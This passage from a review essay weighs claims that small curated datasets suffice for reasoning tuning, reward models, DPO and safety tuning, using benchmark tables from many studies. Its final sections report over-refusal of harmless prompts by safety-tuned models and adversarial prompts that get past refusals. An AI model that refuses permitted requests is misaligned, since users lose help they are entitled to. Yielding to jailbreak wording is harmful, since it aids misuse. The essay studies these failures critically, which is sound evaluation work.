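| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 53.0 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 problems | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

Going from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples added 12 to 15 points on AIME and 21 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, but only 1 on MATH500. A researcher who looked only at MATH500 would have concluded that performance had stopped improving. Scores also dipped and jumped as the dataset grew, in ways that repeated training and testing didn't fully explain, so comparing two neighbouring dataset sizes can mislead.

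The researchers also plotted results for the LIMO and s1.1 datasets on this 7B model and report that their own data performed better across scales. The comparison is fair because it uses the same starting model and tests. It suggests that LIMO and s1.1 weren't especially efficient choices of data, at least for a smaller model than the one their makers used.

The study still supports part of the selection claim. Choosing harder questions, or questions that drew longer answers from a language model, raised scores by an average of 4 points in mathematics and 6 in coding compared with random selection. Removing wrong or low-quality answers didn't help, which fits the s1 team's decision to keep incorrect solutions. Drawing coding questions from the two best sources instead of 16 raised the average score by about 5 points. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, found that variety matters more than the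 quality of individual examples. The findings probably differ because the researchers in this study had already ranked the sources by how well they worked.

The best evidence on dataset size for 32-billion-parameter models comes from *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), which groups the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty. The next table gives its results on the hard problems, as reproduced in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025). The scores are averages over eight attempts, and the starting model is Qwen2.5 32B.

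| Tuning examples | Score on hard AIME problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 28.4 |
| 2,000 | 35.4 |
| 10,000 | 52.1 |
| 114,000 | 47.9 |
| 1 million | 64.9 |

The first thousand examples raised the score a lot, but ten thousand nearly doubled it again. Training on 114,000 examples gave a lower score than training on 10,000, possibly because the sets come from different sources. The hard problems are only part of a 30-problem exam, so each score is based on very few questions.

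*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* found that models tuned on small datasets could potentially solve as many AIME 2024 problems as R1 when given several attempts. They were much less accurate on any single attempt because they were less stable when exploring a problem and calculating. A small dataset may be enough to teach a model to find a solution sometimes, while more data helps it do so reliably. The paper also found that careful curation of small datasets brought only marginal gains.

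More recent evidence comes from agent tasks, which take a model many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a software project. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B tuned on 316 to 100,000 examples. On a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the model scored 24.3% with 10,000 examples, 26.3% with 31,600 and 39.7% with 100,000. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, its score rose from 7.9% with 31,600 examples to 10.9% with 100,000. Neither score had levelled off at 100,000 examples.

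*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still repeats the original claim that 1,000 examples are enough for a "competitive reasoning model", and takes this to show that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. The s1 results support rough parity with o1-preview in mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about pretraining because the starting model had already been through Alibaba's post-training.

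### When a small curated set should win

Dohmatob and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why less data is sometimes better. They study a much simpler problem than language modelling, one that they can solve exactly. Each example x is a list of d random numbers, and its true label is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a boundary it falls:

y = sign(x · w\*),

where w\* is the direction that defines the boundary. The training labels come from a "generator", which uses its own direction w_g and so may get some labels wrong. The generator's quality is ρ, the cosine of the angle between w_g and w\*, and the share of labels it gets wrong is

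error = arccos(ρ) / π.

A perfect generator has ρ = 1 and makes no errors. With ρ = 0.9, it mislabels about 14% of examples.

A selector with a third direction, w_o, then decides which examples to keep. The "keep hard" rule keeps examples close to the selector's boundary, where |x · w_o| is at most a threshold α. The "keep easy" rule keeps examples where |x · w_o| is at least α. In a version meant to resemble LIMO and s1, the selector also discards examples whose labels differ from its predictions. A linear model then learns from the remaining examples.

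Dohmatob and colleagues derive the linear model's test error as the number of examples and d grow together at a fixed ratio. When data are plentiful and the selector is excellent, the best way to choose a subset of a given size is to keep hard examples if the generator is also excellent and easy ones if the generator is poor.

This happens because examples near the boundary are the most informative about where it lies, but only if their labels are right. A generator whose boundary is slightly tilted makes most of its labeling mistakes there, so "keep hard" tends to select the mislabeled examples.

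To see whether discarding data helps at all, the researchers calculated the error for every fraction of data kept, with small and large datasets and with strong and weak generators. Using all the data was best in three of the four cases. A small set of hard examples was better only when the dataset was large and the generator was strong. With few examples, the model needs all of them to reduce noise, so discarding some does more harm than good.

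Simulations matched the formulas, with an average relative error of 1.8%. An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed a similar pattern. Training on easy examples worked better when the model that supplied the labels had learned from 160,000 images, but training on hard examples worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

Dohmatob and colleagues then apply the theory to AIME, treating the starting language model as the generator. They argue that Qwen2.5 is strong on most AIME problems, so a small set of hard examples is enough to refine it, but that it needs more data for the hardest problems, where it is weak. This reading of the results is plausible and fits LIMO's failure with Qwen1.5, but the theory matches the experiments only loosely in several places.

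The evidence that less was more on AIME as a whole is a difference of one problem. The s1 paper compares 56.7% for a model trained on 1,000 examples with 53.3% for a model trained on all 59,000. But only the 56.7% includes the gain from adding "Wait". Without that gain, the model trained on 1,000 examples scored 50.0%, which is one problem fewer than the model trained on all 59,000.

The linear model in the theory also has no pretraining, and the generator only labels the training data. Gemini wrote the solutions in s1, and people and several models wrote those in LIMO, so the starting model's strength enters the theory only by analogy. The rule that discards wrong labels also describes s1 poorly, since nearly half of the answers in its training data were wrong.

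Finally, nobody has measured ρ for a language model. Dohmatob and colleagues call Qwen2.5 strong on average problems and weak on hard ones after seeing which amount of data worked better on each. A real test would measure a model's accuracy on each group of problems before any tuning, then use the theory to predict which groups need only a small dataset.

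## Are claims for small preference datasets exposed to the same problem?

Researchers claim that a small preference dataset is enough to train a reward model, which then scores an assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. They also claim it is enough for DPO, which trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs.

The mathematics of the two is almost the same. A reward model gives a response y to a prompt x the score r(x, y). For a pair with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₀, the usual training loss is

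loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. DPO uses the same loss but replaces r(x, y) with β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the assistant and the reference model give to the response, and β is a constant.

Researchers evaluate reward models differently, however. The standard test has been *RewardBench* (2024), which has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model is right if it scores the chosen response higher, and the overall score averages its accuracy on ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Guessing gives 50%. No LLM judge compares responses during the test, so a judge's taste can't inflate the score directly. DPO, by contrast, produces an assistant, which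 researchers often evaluate with win rates, so small-data claims about DPO have the same weakness as those about instruction data.

### Two small datasets at the top of RewardBench

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released 10,681 pairs of responses. The NVIDIA team trained a 340-billion-parameter reward model on them that scored 92.0 on RewardBench, the best result at the time. Llama 3 70B, trained on the same data, scored 88.8. The team also trained the 70B model on three older datasets. RewardBench's main score leaves out the optional "Prior Sets" category.

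| Tuning data, Llama 3 70B | RewardBench | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer (the predecessor) | 66.1 | 67.7 |

HelpSteer2 has about a tenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, but the reward model trained on it scored 15 points higher. HelpSteer2 is small only in its number of pairs. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the team and its contractor discarded about half of the ratings. Weighted kappa for helpfulness, a measure of agreement between raters, rose from 0.47 in the first batch to 0.79 in the final data. The reward model also learned to predict all five ratings, which carry more information than a label marking the better response.

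As with LIMA and Alpaca, this shows that a small, careful dataset can beat larger, lower-quality ones. The lead also depends on the test, since the HelpSteer2 model scored lowest of the four on Prior Sets. Wang and colleagues think HelpSteer2 models do badly there because many competing models were trained on data from the same sources as that test.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the selection claim for preference data in *Skywork-Reward*. This team, from Skywork AI, is not the one behind DEITA. They gathered 378,000 pairs from public datasets, kept about 80,000, and compared these with the full pool and with Preference 700K, a mixture from another group. The table gives RewardBench scores.

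| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Full Skywork pool, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Selected, about 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Selected, without overlapping prompts, about 77,000 pairs | 93.1 | 94.3 |

The full Skywork pool scored 4.5 to 4.9 points higher than Preference 700K, so most of the improvement came from changing the sources. Selecting 80,000 pairs from that pool added 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. With 2,985 test items and accuracy near 92%, the standard error of one score is at least 0.5 points, so the smaller gain could be chance. The paper doesn't compare the selected pairs with a random 80,000 from the same pool, which might have done almost as well, since removing nearly four-fifths of the data hardly changed the scores.

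The 80,000 pairs also depend on a much larger dataset. About 73% of them come from Magpie, which was labelled with scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM was trained on Preference 700K, according to the team's follow-up paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). A developer who copied the method without a good reward model would first have to train one, probably on far more than 80,000 pairs.

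There was also contamination. RewardBench's maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in one part of the selected data seemed to overlap with the test. Scores rose slightly after the team removed those prompts, so the overlap probably hadn't inflated the original result. Preference 700K had about 15,000 overlapping prompts.

Further filtering to 66,000 pairs raised the 27B model's score to 96.3, and adding 20,000 carefully chosen pairs raised it to 96.8. The team didn't release these models, because they couldn't tell whether such scores came from "overfitting or genuinely improved reward signals".

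### What happened on harder benchmarks

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the models to train an assistant.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test, from new prompts written by people. They report that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and that its scores correlate highly with results in later training. The test has 1,865 cases in six subsets, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Except in the subset on ties, each case has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

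The first Skywork models fell from 93.1 to 71.8 (8B) and from 94.3 to 75.3 (27B). Part of the drop comes from the format, in which a model must beat three rejected responses. If it beats each one 93.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it beats all three about 81% of the time (0.931³). The format could therefore account for about 12 of the 21 points the 8B model lost, but probably accounts for fewer, because errors on the same prompt tend to occur together. The rest of the drop suggests that the new cases are harder.

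The 27B model scored 96.9 on safety but only 37.5 on precise instruction following, where it must recognise which response meets a prompt's exact requirements. It was also strongly influenced by style on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise the better content when two responses differ in style. It scored 88.9 at the easiest of the three difficulty levels and 42.1 at the hardest, below the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model can therefore be swayed by style much as an LLM judge can, and RewardBench didn't reveal this.

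These drops don't show that small preference datasets are worse than large ones. Scores also fell for reward models trained on more data, and the best RewardBench 2 score among eight earlier open models, 76.7, came from a 70B model in a follow-up to HelpSteer2 that added preference labels to the ratings. A fair test would be to train the same base model on the small and large datasets and compare the results on RewardBench 2. The HelpSteer2 and first Skywork papers predate RewardBench 2 and compared datasets only on RewardBench, so their claims to beat larger datasets remain untested on the newer benchmark.

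### More data or cleaner data?

Liu and colleagues abandoned small datasets in their second paper. They had compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench didn't consistently do better on seven newer tests than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. The team blamed preference datasets that were narrow, labelled by language models or poorly checked.

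The Skywork team collected 40 million preference pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept 26 million. Both versions of the team's 8B reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the base model doesn't explain the difference between them.

| Benchmark | First version, about 77,000 pairs | Second version, 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 |
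| PPE Preference (votes from Chatbot Arena) | 62.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness (answers with a known solution) | 62.5 | 83.4 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench (content against style) | 64.7 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench (correct against incorrect answers) | 62.9 | 80.0 |
| Average | 69.1 | 85.8 |

The second version gained only 3 points on RewardBench but 12 to 28 on the other benchmarks. A researcher who looked only at RewardBench would have seen little reason to collect more than 77,000 pairs.

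The two versions differ in both the quality and the quantity of their data, but other experiments in the paper partly separate these effects. Using an early version of the collection, the team compared reward models trained on unchecked pairs with models trained on checked pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, whereas scores rose steadily as the team added checked pairs. The smaller, checked dataset also did better than the larger, unchecked one.

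Cleaning the data took more than asking another model for its opinion. In one round of the process, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. The annotators' working conditions mattered too:

- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points.
- Those who also had guidelines written for each prompt added 1.1.
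- Those who could also use search engines and other tools, and had to check facts and run code, added 3.2.

Each group labelled a different set of pairs, and models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the first gain could be noise.

Another result supports a weaker version of the small-data claim. During a training run on 16 million pairs, the 8B model passed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on only about 290,000 pairs, as measured by the average of six benchmarks. That is still more than three times the size of the first Skywork dataset, and choosing good pairs had required the whole pipeline.

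More data probably still helped after that. The released 8B model averages 86.0 on those six benchmarks, compared with 73.3 for the earlier 70B model. Adding the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised its seven-benchmark average from 85.8 to 88.6. Liu and colleagues haven't checked why this works and acknowledge that some reversed labels may be wrong.

### DPO with a few thousand pairs

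Wang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 for DPO. They took the more helpful response in each pair as the preferred one and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. They started from Llama 3 70B, which they had tuned on 100,000 conversations. Separately, they trained the same starting model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using their reward model.

| | Starting assistant | After DPO | After PPO | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
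|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.96 | 8.04 | 8.13 | 8.16 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | 32.9 | 30.7 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 39.6 | 41.8 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.3 | 63.2 | 56.3 | 61.8 |
| Average response length, characters | 1,514 | 1,532 | 1,497 | 1,683 |

The scores in the first three rows come from LLM judges and barely moved. The standard error of each AlpacaEval score is about 1.4 points, so the 2.2-point drop after DPO is within the noise, as is the 2.2-point rise on Arena-Hard. Response length barely changed either, so length bias isn't a concern. TruthfulQA, the only test with reference answers, moved more, rising by 3 points after DPO and falling by 4 after PPO. That is a 7-point difference between two assistants that an LLM judge would rate about the same. The researchers suspect that PPO did badly because HelpSteer2 has few multiple-choice prompts.

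The paper claims that on every metric, at least one of its models matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, which had 10 million training examples. That is true, but none of its models matched Meta's on all four metrics. The DPO model was ahead on TruthfulQA but almost 4 points behind on AlpacaEval, while the PPO model was close on AlpacaEval but more than 5 points behind on TruthfulQA.

The starting assistant scored similarly, so most of the performance also came from the 100,000 conversations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many preference pairs an assistant needs. It included no comparison with a random subset or a larger preference dataset, and no tests with reference answers in mathematics, coding or broad knowledge. More than half of Arena-Hard's prompts are coding problems, but an LLM judge assessed the answers.

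Like the first Skywork collection, PiKa's preference data depends on a larger dataset. Yin and colleagues report that DPO on 30,000 PiKa pairs led to an Arena-Hard score of 43.7, compared with 33.3 for Magpie's preference data and 25.3 for UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. But the reward model that labelled PiKa's pairs was the 8B Skywork model, which was trained on 26 million pairs.

### What the judge's score hides

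Feuer and colleagues provide the clearest before-and-after evidence on DPO. They compared versions of Llama 3 8B tuned on three instruction datasets with copies that had also gone through DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The first three columns are groups of tests with reference answers.

| | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
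| Tulu mixture, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Arena-Hard alone gives an incomplete picture of the six models. All three assistants score much higher on it after DPO, and the Magpie model with DPO scores more than twice as high as any other. The Tulu model without DPO scores lowest on Arena-Hard, but it has the highest knowledge score and the second-highest scores for instruction following and safety. Across the six models, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and world knowledge is −0.6, although six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

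World knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points after DPO in all three cases. These losses are larger than sampling error, with 95% intervals of about ±0.5 points, though changes in answer format may account for part of them. The changes in instruction following are within the intervals of about 3.5 points. The Magpie model's 5-point safety gain is real, so DPO did more than change its style. But its judged score rose by 22.8 points, and nothing else in the table improved nearly as much. The same model's answers lost only 13% of their judged score when the researchers put a factual error in each one.

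The UltraChat result is less certain because another table in the paper lists that model's Arena-Hard score before DPO as 4.36 instead of 9.2, and its safety score after DPO as 46.8 instead of 48.5. With those figures, the judged gain would be about twice as large and the safety score would have fallen by about a point. The direction of the main result would be the same.

That second table also tests four other preference methods on the UltraChat model. All of them raised the judged score, to between 10.6 and 15.7, so large judged gains aren't unique to DPO. But none improved on the starting model in all three groups of tests. ORPO, for example, slightly raised knowledge and instruction following but lowered safety from 47.9 to 43.1.

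All these runs used the same preference dataset at the same size, so they can't show how much preference data is enough. Feuer and colleagues expect the choice of dataset to matter, especially if it adds much more data. Their results do show how a claim that a small dataset is enough for DPO could be mistaken. If training on a tenth of UltraFeedback produced the same response style as training on all of it, the two models could tie on Arena-Hard even if the full dataset had improved safety more or harmed knowledge more. Detecting that would require running the reference tests before and after DPO, using random subsets of several sizes.

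## Are models tuned on small datasets safe on tests their authors did not write?

Developers can't foresee every harmful request, so a model tuned on a small dataset has to generalize from a few example refusals to many requests that look nothing like the ones in the examples.

Of LIMA's 1,000 training examples, 13 paired a toxic or malicious prompt with a response that refused all or part of the request and explained why. Zhou and colleagues judged 24 of LIMA's responses to 30 sensitive prompts from the test set (80%) to be safe. LIMA responded safely to six of the 10 prompts that had malicious intent.

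The standard-error formula used for LIMA's win rates is unreliable for samples this small. The Wilson interval works better. For a proportion p from n prompts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

( p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The confidence interval for 24 safe responses out of 30 runs from about 63% to 90%. For malicious requests, where 6 out of 10 responses were safe, it runs from 31% to 83%, so LIMA might mishandle anywhere from about one in six to more than two-thirds of them.

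The paper also gives a safety score only for LIMA, so there is nothing to compare it with. Contrary to Nardo's complaint, the other models did answer these prompts, which were part of the main test set. Zhou and colleagues did not test a version of LIMA trained without the 13 examples, so nobody knows how much those examples contributed. They do acknowledge that an adversarial prompt, one worded to get around a model's refusals, can often draw a weak response from LIMA.

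### What a safety score can hide

Test prompts may resemble the training examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained one model to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and another to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions, such as a demand for a step-by-step guide. The model trained on questions followed harmful instructions more often than the other did, which a test made up only of questions could have missed.

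Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA was more likely to respond unsafely when users implied a malicious aim without stating it. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and wanted it to "look natural", LIMA suggested a medicine and explained how to give it.

A safety score can also hide over-refusal, which *XSTest* (2023), a small handmade test, is meant to reveal. Its safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", only look dangerous, and a good model should answer them. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the test pairs these with truly unsafe prompts to check whether a system responds to the user's intent or to a keyword, such as "kill" in "kill a process", which means stopping a program.

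Finally, the scoring method may misclassify responses. For one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with "No" or "I am sorry". Under that rule, "No problem, here is the recipe" is a refusal and "I can't help with that" is not. Model judges make mistakes too. Bianchi and colleagues trained a harmfulness scorer that rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful, because its training data came only from attempts to provoke a model. They fixed this by training a second scorer with harmless conversations added, and it showed the same gains in safety.

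A general win rate cannot replace these tests, because in Feuer and colleagues' experiments the judges' overall scores tracked safety much less closely than they tracked style.

### Adding safety examples to a general dataset

Bianchi and colleagues started with 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and added 100 to 2,000 safety examples. They took the harmful prompts from a public collection of attempts to provoke a model, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of them refusals. They then tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. Because they added the safety examples to a much larger dataset, the study doesn't test whether a thousand examples are enough for everything an assistant needs.

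The harmful requests covered malicious instructions, hate speech, controversial topics and physically dangerous advice, in sets of 40 to 178 prompts. Two automatic scorers rated the responses, and two of the researchers compared some of them by hand without knowing which model wrote which. Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 added safety examples, and the researchers conclude that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

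Over-refusal rose as well. With 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that looked harmful.

This change did not show up in the general benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on tests of reading (BoolQ), elementary science (OpenBookQA) and physical common sense (PIQA), and the win rate against DaVinci003 on 300 AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by ChatGPT.

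| Safety examples added to LLaMA 7B | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 500 | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 2,000 | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

These scores are good evidence that safety tuning preserved the model's knowledge. But the three accuracy tests offer a fixed choice of answers, so a model has little chance to refuse, and few AlpacaEval requests sound dangerous. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the 2,000-example model was as helpful as the original.

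Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests. They expected expert attackers to get around the training, which they described as a way to make misuse harder.

### STAR-1: a thousand examples for reasoning models

Work on reasoning models applied the small-data claim to safety more directly. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites LIMA, LIMO and s1 as precedents for its set of 1,000 examples. The researchers started with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 public sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek's R1 then wrote reasoning and an answer for each one, with a safety policy for that type of request in its prompt. GPT-4o graded the results on three criteria, and only 2,368 got full marks on all of them. The researchers cut these to 1,000, balancing the types of harm and the sources.

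They tuned five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and measured safety on four tests. Two tests use plainly harmful requests, one uses toxic conversations with real users, and the fourth, WildJailbreak, uses adversarially worded prompts. They used Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe content, to judge the responses. The table gives the average share of safe responses and the average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge.

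| Model size | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety before tuning | 35.8 | 45.4 | 55.7 | 64.5 | 68.4 |
| Safety after tuning | 90.3 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| Reasoning before tuning | 44.2 | 60.4 | 56.3 | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| Reasoning after tuning | 43.0 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 76.1 |

Safety improved greatly and reasoning changed little. The largest loss, 3 points for the 7B model, came from three tests with fewer than 200 questions each. On the one large test, with about 12,000 questions, no model's score changed by more than 1.3 points.

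Wang and colleagues also compared their data with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples of safe responses from R1. Averaged over the two smallest models, the safety score was 67% with 1,000 random SafeChain examples, 71% with all 40,000 and 92% with the 1,000 examples in STAR-1. Adding more SafeChain data helped only slightly, while switching to STAR-1 helped much more. But as with LIMA and Alpaca, the two datasets differ in more than size. The paper doesn't report results for all 40,961 of the team's own examples or for a random 1,000 of them. A set of 1,000 examples with middling grades reached 80%, so selection by grade probably accounts for part of the gain.

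On XSTest, two of the STAR-1 models answered only 68.9% of the harmless prompts on average, counting a partial refusal as half an answer. To raise this rate, the team wrote harmless variants of the training prompts and added 915 of them, nearly doubling the size of the dataset. The rate rose to 78.1%, but the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### How STAR-1 did in other teams' tests

Most teams that re-tested STAR-1 were proposing a rival method, so they had some incentive to show its weaknesses. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025), whose own dataset also has 1,000 examples, reports a detailed re-test. The STAR-1 models rarely complied with plainly harmful requests, in line with the original results. The table compares the original and re-test results on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and adds the re-test's XSTest figures.

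| STAR-1 model | 1.5B | 7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts, original test | 15.2% | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| Compliance with adversarial prompts, re-test | 40.0% | 30.0% | 12.8% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered, re-test | 34.0% | 66.8% | 78.0% |

Much of the gap on adversarial prompts probably comes from the scoring. The original test counted answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, while the re-test counted answers that complied with the request. Even before tuning, the 7B model's failure rate was 50% by the first method and 86% by the second. STAR-1 removed most of the 7B model's failures by either measure, but how many remain depends heavily on the scoring method. The smallest model complied with 40% of the adversarial requests and also refused most of the harmless ones.

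Over-refusal seems milder in larger models. *STAR-S* (2026), which also proposes a rival method, reports that two 14B models tuned on STAR-1 refused 15% to 16% of harmless prompts, averaged over XSTest and a similar test. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a STAR-1 model refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

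In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), who were not proposing a rival dataset, tested a 7B model tuned on STAR-1. The model handled every plainly stated harmful request safely, but it gave unsafe answers in 45% of cases where it had to infer the harmful aim. Its over-refusal rate also rose from 1.6% to 36.4%. LIMA's answer about the barking dog shows the same weakness in inferring harmful aims.

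### Plain requests and adversarial ones

Testing a model only on plainly worded harmful questions can hide how often it fails on adversarial versions of them. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones. They tested each model on 50 harmful questions, worded plainly and in two adversarial versions. Before tuning, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 4% of the plain questions and 92% of those in the harder adversarial version.

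After tuning on their best-designed reasoning examples, the figures were 0% and 18%. A small dataset can therefore improve a model's responses to adversarial prompts as well as plain ones. With only 50 questions, however, the confidence interval around 18% is about 10% to 31%.

The content of the examples mattered a lot. When all 1,000 safety examples gave the same short refusal without reasoning, a 7B model's average rate of unsafe answers stayed at 63%. The same data cut Qwen3-14B's rate from 60% to 1%, but its score on a coding test fell from 64% to 26%. This is a much larger loss of general ability than either Bianchi and colleagues or the STAR-1 team found.

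Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 and concluded that about 1,000 was enough. Without the 100 harmless training examples, over-refusal on the 7B model reached 54.7%. With them, it was between 7% and 12% for the three best-designed datasets. But both these examples and the 150 different prompts used to measure over-refusal came from XSTest. The low figures may partly reflect the similarity between the two sets, so a test with harmless prompts from another source would be more convincing.

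### Changing refusals and making a model safe

The evidence that a few examples change refusals is strong, because the effect is large and appears across several teams, model families and judges. The effect also has a plausible explanation. In and colleagues asked reasoning models whether requests were harmful, and found that they could identify harmful requests about as well as ordinary assistants could, but often complied with them anyway. Adding an instruction to judge the request first cut the 7B model's compliance from 80% to 55% without any training. If a model can already recognise most harmful requests, a small dataset only has to teach it to check and to act on the result, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

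To be safe and useful, a model has to refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar forms while still answering harmless ones. The evidence doesn't show that a few examples are enough for this. STAR-1 models did well on plain harmful requests, but in other teams' tests they complied with many adversarial or implied ones and refused many harmless requests. Both the STAR-1 team and Zhang and colleagues found that adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal but made models somewhat less safe.

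These failures don't show that a larger dataset would succeed. Fu and colleagues tested 15 leading models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all were less likely to refuse when they had to infer the harmful aim. Feuer and colleagues found that safety scores rose with dataset size, but their datasets also differed in source and content. A fair test of size would hold source and content constant, include the same share of harmless prompts in the small and large datasets, and use test requests that neither dataset resembles.
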